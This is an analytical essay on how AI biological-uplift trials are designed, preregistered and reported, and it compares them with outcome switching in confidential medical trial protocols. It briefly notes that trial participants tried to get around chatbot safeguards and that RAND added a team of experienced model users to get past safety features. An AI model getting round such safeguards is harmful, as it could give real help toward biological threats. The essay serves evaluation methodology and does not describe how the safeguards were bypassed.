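The choice of steps also affected the result. For virus production, the registered milestone required a score above 25 per cent on an intermediate measure, and ten people in each arm reached it. The later analysis used a cut-off of 5 per cent on the same measure, and the AI arm did better. The team had a fair reason to look earlier in each task, because the milestones came too late to show how far most people had got.

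### Too few completions to settle the question

The trial was designed to detect a much larger effect. Based on pilot simulations, the team expected 18.8 per cent of people to complete the core tasks without the models and 40.4 per cent with them. At those rates, 75 people per arm gave the trial 90 per cent power. But only about 6 per cent of participants succeeded.

Outside experts made the same mistake. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: biosecurity experts, virologists, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12 per cent without the models and 27 per cent with them. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, at 30 and 40 per cent. If the median forecast had been right, the trial would have had about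 76 per cent power.

Overestimates like these are common. In *Forecasting Social Science*, Della Vigna and Vivalt (2025) compared forecasts with results for 66 research projects and found that forecasters overestimate effects on average. A team that bases its sample size on expert forecasts should therefore plan for a smaller effect than the experts expect.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the 6.6 per cent success rate observed in the internet arm, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent. A new trial would need roughly 250 people per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

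The 95 per cent interval for the primary endpoint is consistent with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. In percentage points, it runs from a decrease of 9.9 to an increase of 6.9. The imaginary developer with its ten-point limit could therefore declare dangerous uplift ruled out, but a developer that had set its limit at a doubling could not. When few people succeed unaided, a large relative gain can fall below a limit set in percentage points, so a plan has to state which scale it uses.

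Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. They designed the trial to detect a benefit rather than to rule one out, and they give no figure for "substantially".

Parry and colleagues partly filled this gap by asking their forecasters in advance how different trial results would change their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after the real result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. These are opinions about risk, but the exercise shows that a team can ask people to commit to how they will interpret a result before they know it.

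### Who could have stopped publication

A ten-member advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the trial's design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing, and authorised publication. Two of the trial's three funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. The Forum is an industry body whose members include all three companies whose models were tested.

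Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation, but don't say the same about publication. They also don't say how the board reached its decision, whether it had seen the results by then, or whether the funders' representatives took part.

A board that can authorise publication can presumably refuse it. Nothing suggests that this board distorted the report, but the null result made its decision easy. A finding of strong uplift would have been embarrassing for the developers and possibly hazardous to publicise. If the board had refused publication, outsiders could not have told whether it was concerned about safety or about the companies. It would be safer for the board to review the hazards before unblinding and agree to let the primary result be published whatever it is, even if some details are withheld.

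Registration would have made it harder for the team to stay silent about the trial, although AsPredicted entries stay private until the authors release them. The 77 forecasters would have made it harder too, because they knew the trial was under way and some would surely have asked what happened to it.

### Harmless stand-ins

The team could safely publish its exact success standards, its amendments and the reasons for them because the tasks posed little danger. Participants worked with low-risk materials, the virus they tried to produce doesn't cause disease and cannot replicate on its own, and the tasks did not form a single process. Danger is therefore a poor argument for keeping the plans of similar trials secret.

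Using stand-in tasks made the trial somewhat less realistic. Hong and colleagues note that they left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and that they simplified some tasks, especially cloning. Active Site adds that the virus in the trial is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Most of the forecasters expected success on these tasks to correlate with the ability to construct an influenza virus, but the trial didn't test this. A developer or government that needs an answer about the dangerous task itself may have to run a trial whose protocol it can't publish.

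Time is another obstacle. One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), notes that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. The trial's paper appeared almost six months after the last session, and by then the companies had released newer models. Filing the plan caused little of that delay. A developer with a shorter trial and a release date to meet could still file its endpoint, thresholds and tests before the first participant arrives.

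## Uplift trials whose protocols were withheld

Active Site could publish its plan because its tasks were harmless. Other teams test people on dangerous tasks or with unreleased models, and outsiders see far less of their plans. The closest thing to a count of such trials comes from Paskov and colleagues, whose interviewees expected three of their 16 studies to stay unpublished for proprietary or security reasons.

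That figure probably understates the secrecy. The team found its first candidates through a quick literature search and asked them to suggest others, a method that tends to find people who publish. It approached 53 experts in mid-2025. Of the 16 who took part, 13 worked for universities or independent research institutes, one for a government body and only one for an AI company, although the team had contacted industry several times. Paskov and colleagues think that companies do run such trials, but that limits on disclosure kept their staff from taking part. The sample also mixes fields, so it can't be used to estimate what share of biological trials stays secret.

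One interviewee proposed that teams with security or commercial concerns consult an advisory board of outside experts. For a trial on bioterrorism tasks, the board might include national security advisers, who would judge which details are too dangerous to publish. Paskov and colleagues pair this with tiered access, in which the public gets a summary and a smaller group gets the sensitive material.

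Both ideas would let more people see the protocol, but neither would establish when the team wrote it. A board that first sees the protocol alongside the finished report can't tell whether someone rewrote the endpoint a week earlier. It would need a dated copy from before the trial.

Another interviewee said that researchers can use a contract to secure the right to publish. Paskov and colleagues add that this depends on bargaining power, which is weak when researchers rely on a developer for access to its model. A developer might more readily accept a contract that requires a sealed plan, since it would not have to agree in advance to publish anything.

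### Fifty comparisons in OpenAI's 2024 trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 student-level participants. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know which participants had GPT-4 scored each answer out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

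OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, for a total of 50 comparisons. With GPT-4, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness, and the students scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. None of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

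Correcting for 50 tests would make the trial much less likely to detect a real effect. Suppose GPT-4 had raised the biologists' scores by 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a large effect. With 25 people in each arm and a one-sided threshold of 0.05, the trial would have had about an 87 per cent chance of detecting it. Dividing the threshold by 50 would cut that chance to about 34 per cent.

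Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI shouldn't have corrected for multiple comparisons at all. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is for scientists who run many unrelated tests without a hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that the model makes people more accurate, and could have tested it once. Marcus thought the mistake was probably innocent, but he described it as the reverse of p-hacking because it made a real warning look like noise. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also identified the correction as the critics' core objection. He noted that without the correction, the trial would have counted as evidence that the chatbot could help someone create a biological threat.

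Which side is right depends on what OpenAI set out to test. It needed to correct for multiple comparisons if it would have announced uplift on finding any one of the 50 differences significant, but not if total accuracy was its primary endpoint. OpenAI mentions no plan lodged before the trial, so outsiders cannot tell which was the case. Marcus also chose his test after seeing the results. Total accuracy is a natural choice, but so are completeness and the share of people who reach a dangerous score.

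Some of his supporting evidence is weaker than the main objection. He pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more biologists reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coins all coming up tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 biologists did all five tasks, so a few strong people in one arm could have raised its count on every task. He also noted that on one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it. A one-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.17 for that difference, without correcting for his having picked the most striking task.

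He proposed a larger trial of experts with a single preregistered test, which would have prevented most of the argument. OpenAI conceded part of the case, writing that standard methods are designed to limit false positives, but that a false negative can be much more harmful in an evaluation meant to give early warning. It also asked how developers could set such "tripwire" thresholds in advance.

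OpenAI treated a score of 8 as the level for increased concern, although strictly only a 10 meant that someone had completed the task. It also reported results at other cut-offs. The results at 7 and 8 were similar, so the choice of 8 over 7 did not produce the null result. Too few people scored 9 or 10 for an analysis of most tasks at those levels. Reporting alternative cut-offs can partly replace a lodged plan, but only for the alternatives a team decides to show.

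The two groups' results should be compared with care because the biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. OpenAI estimated that refusals or technical errors occurred in about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the biologists'. The students' smaller gain may therefore be due more to the safeguards than to the students themselves. A plan could have stated beforehand which version would support a conclusion about the model's capabilities.

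### A team added partway through

Walsh also examined a RAND study from the same period, in which 15 three-person teams each planned a biological attack under one of four scenarios. All teams had internet access, and some also had one of two chatbots, which RAND did not name. Outside evaluators scored the plans and found no significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot.

Partway through the study, the researchers noticed that some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features, so they enrolled a "black cell" of people with long experience of language models. The black cell's average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than access to a model.

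The researchers learned something by adding this team, and they reported the addition openly. But it made the study harder to interpret, because they had picked the team for its skill. If they had lodged a plan, they would have stated in an amendment why they were adding the team, whether they had already seen any scores, and whether the team's result would count in the main comparison. Researchers who add skilled users after disappointing scores, and then count them with everyone else, can find uplift that the original design would not have found.

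Walsh also objected to RAND's summary, which said that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor. The trial had measured only the quality of written plans. A team could prevent this kind of overstatement by filing in advance the sentence it intends to publish for each possible result. An accurate sentence for RAND's result would have been "We found no significant difference in the quality of plans."

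### Changes between system cards

Developers now report some uplift trials in their system cards, and the design can change from one card to the next. Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 mainly tested how well people could plan to acquire a bioweapon. For Claude Opus 4.5, later in 2025, the company gave people with PhD-level expertise a virology task and reported that those with the model did 1.97 times as well as those with only the internet. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports scores between 0 and 1 for PhD-level biologists. Those with model access scored 0.64 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, and even the best plans were not fully workable.

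Moving from planning to virology makes sense because once a company has put stricter safeguards on a model that might help novices, the next question is whether the model helps trained people. The change therefore doesn't show that Anthropic switched endpoints, but a reader can't tell from the scores alone when the company chose the task, the marking scheme or the form of the result. McCaslin and colleagues use the Claude 4 trial as an example of evidence that could be valuable but is worth less if outsiders can't examine how the developer obtained it.

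The choice between a ratio and a difference also affects how a result looks. The Mythos Preview scores amount to a 1.7-fold uplift or a gain of 27 percentage points. In hypothetical trials, people without the model score 25 per cent one year and 50 per cent the next because ordinary search tools have improved, while people with the model score 50 per cent and then 80. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.6 but the difference grows from 25 points to 30, so a developer could report falling uplift and a critic could report rising uplift from the same scores.

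One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this drift in the comparison group a "boiling frog" problem, because small changes in the reference point can hide a large change in what people can do. A developer could avoid the dispute by lodging one measure for several successive models. It could still adopt a better measure if it recorded the reason before the next trial and also reported the old one.

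Tests of models alone also change. McCaslin and colleagues note that, for its tests of o3, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. That aim is fair, but the change makes the new scores hard to compare with the old ones, and a harder test can make a model look less capable.

Other developers have released models without a completed uplift trial or without publishing numbers. When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it was still working on a hands-on laboratory test and relied on multiple-choice tests in the meantime. Meta wrote that it had assessed whether Llama 4 could help people develop biological weapons but gave no figures. Google's 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro compares the model's own answers with those of experts, which is useful but doesn't measure how much the model improves people's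 performance.

A reader can't tell a late trial from one that a developer finished but didn't report. If the developer had filed a plan with an expected end date, a reviewer could at least ask what had happened to the trial.

### Which details are dangerous

OpenAI kept its list of tasks and its marking rubric private because they could help someone do harm. It published the five measures, the scoring scale, the number of participants, the statistical tests and the data behind the results. Its choice suggests that most of the hazard lies in a small part of a protocol.

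| Part of the plan | Reason to withhold it | What the team could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions and materials | They could teach a dangerous procedure | The number of tasks, their length and a redacted example |
| Marking scheme | It works as an answer key and lists common mistakes | The scale, the pass mark and how markers settle disagreements |
| Model and its safeguards | The model may be unreleased, and details could help people bypass its protections | The exact version after release, and whether safeguards were on |
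| Participants' answers | The best ones may contain usable instructions | Scores by arm |
| Primary endpoint, sample size, tests and stopping rule | Rarely any hazard, if the tasks have neutral labels | All of it |
| Thresholds and the action each one triggers | They may reveal a release plan or embarrass the developer | All of it, at the latest with the result |

In the OpenAI trial, a person who missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it, because in practice the failure would have stopped them. Walsh pointed out that someone who got almost everything else right could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing. A different marking rule could have produced a different uplift figure from the same answers. The public plan could name "accuracy out of ten" as the endpoint without specifying how points are awarded, so somebody has to check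 the private rubric too.

Commercial information usually stops being sensitive sooner than hazardous information does. A public protocol might reveal that a company has a new model and when it hopes to release it, but that matters much less once the model is on sale, whereas instructions for a dangerous procedure remain dangerous. The commercially sensitive and hazardous parts of a protocol should therefore have different disclosure dates, and a developer shouldn't use a hazard in one part to justify withholding the whole document.

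Secrecy also serves a scientific purpose during the trial. If a team posted its tasks online beforehand, participants could look up the answers, and people in the control arm could practise with a chatbot at home. Keeping the tasks secret until the last participant has finished protects the comparison between the arms.

Security can also reduce a trial's statistical power. OpenAI vetted participants with criminal background checks, trained them in confidentiality and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. It limited the trial to 100 people, partly because every participant learned something about biological threats and each repeat of the trial would expose a new group. With so few people, the trial could detect only very large effects. That may be the right compromise, but a plan should record it before the results arrive, along with the size of uplift the trial is likely to miss. Otherwise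 a developer can present a null result as evidence that its model is safe, when the sample may have been too small to detect the uplift.

Walsh warned that readers will suspect a conflict of interest when companies fund studies of their own models. Researchers at universities and nonprofits may avoid that conflict, but they can't count on access to unreleased or modified models. A developer that deposited its protocol confidentially would keep control of its model but could no longer change the plan unnoticed.

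### What the STREAM standard rewards

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, partly addresses how to report hazardous details. Under STREAM, a developer omits sensitive material from its public report, gives it to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that third party. The report may include an example task with the dangerous parts redacted, as long as readers can still judge how hard the task is.

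This lets someone outside the company check the withheld material. As with an advisory board, though, that person can confirm that the protocol was written before the trial only if they receive it before the trial starts.

STREAM asks whether a developer set its thresholds before or after running the test, but it gives full marks for either answer, so a developer that admits setting them after seeing the scores can do as well as one that set them beforehand. McCaslin and colleagues recommend setting thresholds first, but they designed STREAM to grade how clearly a developer reports its tests, not how good the tests are.

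STREAM also does not require a developer to have filed, before the results were in, the conditions that would have overturned its overall conclusion. A developer can get half a mark for writing those conditions afterward. It may also change a filed interpretation when new facts emerge, if it acknowledges the change.

These rules make sense for a first reporting standard, since developers would have less reason to answer truthfully if doing so meant failing. But a high STREAM score doesn't mean a developer fixed its plan in advance. Anyone using the score to judge an uplift trial should check the answers to these two questions separately.

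STREAM also calls for reporting how long the relevant staff had to consider the results before the model's release. McCaslin and colleagues note that staff had only hours or days before some past releases. Outside reviewers would need part of that time to compare a confidential plan with the report. If they got the plan after the release, they could still expose a changed endpoint, but too late to affect the release decision that relied on it.

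### The Los Alamos objection

Some researchers doubt that uplift trials should test hypotheses at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and randomly assigned five to use the internet and five to use the internet plus OpenAI's o1 model. Each person had two attempts at a harmless three-day task, getting bacteria to make a particular protein.

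The researchers concluded that aiming for statistical power doesn't suit such studies. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what people do, including their mistakes and how they use the model. They also argue that nobody needs a single unambiguous answer, because regulators and designers don't currently use uplift trials for go-or-stop decisions.

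In their pilot, such a record revealed a problem that a comparison of pass rates would have missed. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The team noticed that instructions about specific equipment were a common point of failure, and suggested that developers might reduce misuse by having models refuse to give them. The pilot had five people in each arm, so the pass rates could not have shown much.

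But even this small study had several possible headlines:

| What counts as success | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The model appears to triple the success rate on the first line, but the two arms differ by one person on each of the others. The researchers published each participant's results, so anyone can work out all three, and they say clearly that the study was too small for a significant finding. A less careful team could have reported only the first line or only the last.

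Romero-Severson and colleagues ask for "multiple, well defined measurements of success" at key points in the task, outcomes that depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement, and a clear standard for when observers may step in. A team can write all of this down before the first participant arrives. It could deposit a list of the errors observers will count, the time limit for each stage, and the words observers may use to help someone who is stuck. In the pilot, staff helped participants who couldn't continue. If observers help one arm more readily than the other, they can create a false difference between the arms or hide a real one.

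A team that preregistered these measures could still report the red button, labeled as an unplanned finding. A later trial could then count how often it happens.

A descriptive study also needs a stopping rule. The Los Alamos team suggests basing the number of people given the model on how persistent an attacker might be. If the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of giving up after each failure, the study should include at least 100 people, so that it can detect a success that happens about 1 per cent of the time. A group of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such success, and a group of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. Without a stopping rule, a team could therefore keep recruiting until it almost always had an alarming result to report, or stop early if it hoped for a reassuring one.

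Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, made before the pilot appeared, drew partly on an uplift trial, which makes it harder to accept the claim that such trials don't feed into go-or-stop decisions. A rich description can inform such a decision, but someone still has to judge whether it calls for more protection. If they don't say beforehand what would worry them, they can read the same description as alarming or harmless.

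Los Alamos's ethics board approved the trial's design and all the experimental protocols before anyone enrolled, so it should have a version from before the trial on file. The board's job was to protect the participants, and nothing suggests that anyone asked it to compare its copy with the report on the trial.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that laboratory trials take too long to repeat for every new model. They propose that a consortium run one or a few large trials, find out where models help people, and use the results to build quicker automated tests. If developers adopted those tests, a choice made after seeing one trial's data could affect many later release decisions, so the consortium would have more reason than a ten-person pilot to lodge its measures before the trial begins.

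## What confidential medical protocols showed when later compared with publications

Like the ethics board at Los Alamos, medical ethics committees, regulators and drug companies keep confidential trial plans on file. Outside researchers have gained access to some of these plans years later and compared them with the published articles. These comparisons show how teams publish when their plans are on file but confidential.

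### How researchers got into the files

For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues began reading the paper files of two Danish ethics committees, for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, in February 2003. They chose trials approved in 1994 and 1995 so that the investigators had had time to finish and publish. They had unrestricted access to the files, whereas an earlier pilot study elsewhere had needed each investigator's permission to see a protocol, so investigators with the most to hide could refuse.

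Companies that want approval to sell a drug in the United States send the drug regulator, the FDA, their protocols and later their results and raw data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They got the reviews of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and those of the four newer drugs from the FDA's website. Half of the 12 drugs had been on the market for more than 11 years when the comparison was published.

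The third set of files became public through lawsuits over gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that Pfizer and Parke-Davis, a company Pfizer later absorbed, sold as Neurontin. Consumers and health insurers sued Pfizer for marketing the drug for conditions the FDA had not approved (off-label uses). Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012) explain in *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* that the plaintiffs' lawyers gave internal company documents to the epidemiologist Kay Dickersin for an expert report, and that Pfizer agreed to waive confidentiality for everything she had examined. The documents first became public in 2008 and included an eight-year-old internal report of negative results from a pain trial.

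### Changed primary endpoints

Chan and colleagues found 274 protocols for randomised trials and matched 102 of them to published articles. They counted an endpoint as primary if the document called it that or, failing that, if the investigators had used it to calculate the sample size. They worked from the latest version of each protocol, so a change that the committee had approved did not count against the trial. Then they looked for four kinds of discrepancy:

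- The article demoted a planned primary endpoint to secondary, or gave it no label.
- The article left out a planned primary endpoint.
- The article presented a new primary endpoint.
- The sample size calculation in the article used a different endpoint from the one in the protocol.

Of the 102 trials, 82 had a primary endpoint named in the protocol, the article or both. Chan and colleagues found a discrepancy between the two documents in 51 of those, or 62 per cent. Articles on 26 trials demoted a planned primary endpoint, and articles on 20 omitted one. In 12 trials a lesser endpoint became primary, and in 11 the new primary endpoint did not appear in the protocol. None of the articles mentioned an amendment, and the investigators had formally amended a primary endpoint only twice across all 102 trials.

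Some of these changes were probably innocent. An endpoint can turn out to be impossible to measure, and some protocols were vague. In four of the ten trials where an unlabelled endpoint became primary, the protocol had not named a primary endpoint. But without a dated amendment giving a reason, the researchers could rarely tell why an endpoint had changed.

Of the 49 investigators who answered a questionnaire, 42 at first said that their trial had no unreported outcomes, but all 42 trials had some. A signed statement that a report follows its plan is therefore a poor substitute for reading the plan.

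A smaller comparison of gabapentin trials had similar results. Dickersin and her colleagues, who published it in 2009, had internal documents for 20 trials, 12 of which the company had published, according to ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*. In eight of the 12, the primary endpoint in the publication differed from the one in the protocol. The protocols for the published trials listed 21 primary endpoints, of which the publications omitted six and demoted four to secondary endpoints. The publications listed 28 primary endpoints, 12 of them new.

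Endpoints also change in trials not run by companies and in trials outside Denmark. The 2014 systematic review *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* cites a range of 40 to 62 per cent for trials with at least one primary endpoint changed, added or dropped. In *Outcome reporting bias in randomized trials*, Chan, Krleža-Jerić and colleagues (2004) compared protocols with publications for trials that a Canadian government funder had approved after rigorous peer review. Chan's commentary *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting* (2008) described selective reporting as a problem in all types of trial, including those with no commercial input.

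### Missing trials and recast results

The FDA's files show how much of the distortion came from trials that never appeared and how much from trials that appeared with a different story. The agency had judged each antidepressant trial by its planned primary endpoint. Turner and colleagues set those judgements against the journals:

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
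|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA counted 51 per cent of the trials as positive. Twenty-three trials were not published. If journals had reported the other 51 accurately, 37 of them, or 73 per cent, would have looked positive. But the journals presented another 11 as positive, which raised the share to 94 per cent. In nine of those 11 trials, the article left out the result on the planned primary endpoint, and in the other two it gave that result less prominence than a positive one.

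The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit can be split in the same way. The average benefit over placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data for all 74 trials. For the published trials alone, it was 0.37 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals' figures. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the exaggeration, and differences between the articles and the FDA's data account for about 0.04. Checking every published antidepressant trial against its plan, even perfectly, would have corrected only the smaller part, because correcting the rest requires a list of all the trials.

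Few articles labelled a primary endpoint, so Turner and colleagues treated the comparison that each article reported first as primary. They excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in them. They could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They do not claim that the drugs are ineffective, since each one beat placebo when they pooled its trials.

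A trial may have no published report because it never began or never finished, rather than because its results were hidden. Chan and colleagues found no publication for 172 of their 274 protocols, a figure that includes such trials. *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* followed up protocols that ethics committees in Switzerland, Britain, Germany and Canada had approved in 2012. Of 360 potentially eligible protocols, 15 were for trials that never started and 14 were for trials that were still running. Comparing the number of protocols with the number of publications therefore requires knowing the status of each trial.

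An official release can have gaps too. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers asked the FDA for everything it could release on the efficacy trials of six antidepressants. Whatever the reason, the documents they received lacked the average improvement in nine adequate trials that had found no significant benefit. These results were also the hardest to find elsewhere, though the researchers found data for four of the nine trials on a company's website.

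*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* later extended the antidepressant comparison with 31 trials of newer drugs, for a total of 105. The FDA had not judged 52 of these trials positive. Of those 52, 25 were published, and ten of the published trials appeared positive because endpoints had been omitted or switched. Another five had abstracts that concluded the treatment worked. A reviewer who compared only the endpoints could have missed the problem in those five, so a check on adherence to a protocol also has to cover the wording of the conclusion.

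Reporting shows signs of improvement. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials had a publication that agreed with the FDA, as did seven of the 15 negative ones; the other eight were unpublished or misreported. Among the older trials that weren't positive, three of 36 had a publication that agreed with the FDA. Public registration had spread in the meantime, but so had other reforms, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

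### Which way the changes ran

Gabapentin's manufacturer planned to publish selectively. Before running trials for an off-label use, it compared the profits it expected from seeking FDA approval with those from a "publication strategy" of running trials and spreading the results through medical journals. Its 1996 assessment for migraine recommended publishing the results "if positive". When a trial missed its planned primary endpoint, the company either did not report it in full or reported it with a different primary endpoint.

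Vedula and colleagues follow one such trial, of pain in diabetic patients. The internal report recorded negative findings in February 2000, but the company did not send a manuscript to a journal until March 2002. The journal rejected it, and reviewers there and at a second journal raised concerns about its methods and company bias. In January 2003 the results appeared in a review article that pooled them with those of four other company trials and claimed an overall benefit. A medical writing firm had drafted the article, but the published version did not acknowledge the firm.

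The Danish changes had no such clear direction. Of the 51 trials with discrepancies, 16 had changes that favoured significant results, 14 had changes that favoured non-significant ones, 11 had a mixture, and 10 were unclear. Chan and colleagues suggest several reasons a team might prefer a non-significant result. For example, it might have dropped a significant finding that favoured the control treatment, or hoped for no difference, as teams often do when they measure side effects.

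Side effects are the closest medical parallel to uplift, because the sponsor usually hopes to find none. The Danish investigators reported them less completely than benefits. In the median trial, 65 per cent of harm outcomes lacked the data needed for a later pooled analysis, compared with 50 per cent of benefit outcomes. The data do not establish whether sponsors hid unwelcome harms. Significant harm results had 4.7 times the odds of full reporting that non-significant ones had, which would be surprising if teams were hiding harms, but this estimate comes from only 18 trials, with an interval from 1.8 to 12. The coding also ignored which arm had done worse, so a significant harm result could favour the new drug.

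### Disputes over what a plan said

Pfizer rejected the 2009 comparison. In a statement that ABC News quoted, the company said the work grew out of a report by the plaintiffs' paid expert and suffered from bias, insufficient data and poor methods. It also said it had supported publication of its gabapentin studies whatever their outcome.

Three investigators in one of the trials raised a more specific objection. In *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin*, Gordh, Jensen and Kalso (2010) strongly disagreed that their article had introduced new primary endpoints. They maintained that their primary measure was the average pain score in the last week of each treatment period. Whoever was right, the exchange shows that a team accused of outcome switching may contest the finding. Reviewers of a confidential plan should let the team answer before they publish a verdict, since readers won't be able to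 check the plan themselves.

The documents can be hard to read accurately. Vedula, Li and Dickersin (2013), in *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents*, used the gabapentin files to check which participants the company had analysed. One researcher extracted the data and a second checked them against the originals. The two researchers agreed on 97.5 per cent of items from the protocols and analysis plans but only 73 per cent of items from the internal reports and publications. A third researcher went back to the documents to settle the differences.

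Some comparisons were impossible. The documents used "withdrawn", "dropped out" and "discontinued" so loosely that the researchers gave up tracing what had happened to participants. An "intention-to-treat" analysis is supposed to count everyone in the arm they were assigned to, but the researchers found six definitions of the term and none matched that meaning. For one trial of bipolar disorder, the internal report listed 42 randomised participants and the publication listed 25, and the researchers could not find out why. An uplift plan that specifies only an analysis of "all participants who completed the study" would cause the same problems.

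### What the holders knew

The Danish committees had the protocols and could have read the articles, but Chan and colleagues mention no case in which a committee noticed a changed endpoint. The researchers believed their study was the first of its kind on a representative group of trials. They gave examples of changes, such as "mean pain intensity" going from primary to unlabelled, but kept the trials anonymous, so no article had to be corrected as a direct result. They called instead for public protocols and for journals to require the original plan with each manuscript.

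The FDA knew that the antidepressant results were weaker than the journals suggested, at least for the trials in its files, because its statisticians had rerun the planned analyses on the raw data before deciding whether to approve each drug. This gave the agency a sounder basis for its decisions, even though the selective articles misled doctors and other researchers. It is the strongest evidence in medicine that filing a plan with a regulator can protect the regulator's decision. The plan had this effect because the agency also received the data and could refuse approval.

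Pfizer held both the gabapentin protocols and the results, so it could see the discrepancies itself, and internal emails discussed how to spin one trial. A sponsor's archive can show what happened, but only if someone can compel the sponsor to disclose it. The consequences were financial. Warner-Lambert, the parent of Parke-Davis, paid $430 million in 2004 to settle charges of promoting the drug for unapproved uses, according to NEJM Clinician. In 2010 a jury awarded the health insurer Kaiser $47.4 million, which was tripled by law to $142.1 million, according to Saris's *Memorandum and Order* (2011). The judge also found fraudulent business practices under Californian law and ordered $95.3 million in restitution. An appeals court upheld the verdicts in 2013 (Justia, *Kaiser Found. Health Plan v. Pfizer, Inc*, 2013). These cases were about marketing, and no court fined the company simply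 for switching an endpoint.

### How far the medical evidence applies to uplift trials

There are too few uplift trials for this kind of audit to estimate precisely how often teams switch endpoints. If reviewers opened the plans of all six biology studies that Paskov and colleagues covered and found no switched endpoints, they could rule out the Danish rate of 62 per cent, but not a rate as high as 39 per cent. Uplift trials would also be difficult to pool because they differ in their tasks, models and control arms, whereas the antidepressant trials all compared a drug with placebo for the same illness.

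Anonymity is also harder to preserve when there are few trials. Chan and colleagues could describe a changed endpoint without identifying the trial because it was one of 102. If reviewers said that one of three recent virology trials had changed its endpoint, people in the field could probably guess which. The parties would do better to agree before the trial that the reviewers may name it, and on what they may say about it.

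The medical rates are not reliable estimates for AI developers, because a developer may hope for a null result. An unpublished uplift trial is also easier to explain in one respect, since the developer could have published it in its own system card and a journal's rejection can't be the reason it is missing. A government or an advisory board might still have asked the developer not to publish. A reviewer who holds the plan can see that the primary endpoint has changed without knowing which result the team wanted.

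The obligation to file is harder to reproduce for uplift trials. Danish investigators filed their protocols because they needed ethical approval, and drug companies filed theirs because they wanted to sell a drug. Active Site registered its plan by choice, and another team could choose not to. The FDA's rule covered only trials that a company meant to use in an application for approval or a change of labelling, so a trial run purely for a publication strategy would fall outside it. A similar rule for uplift trials would need to cover every trial of a given model, including those the developer did not intend to cite in its release decision.

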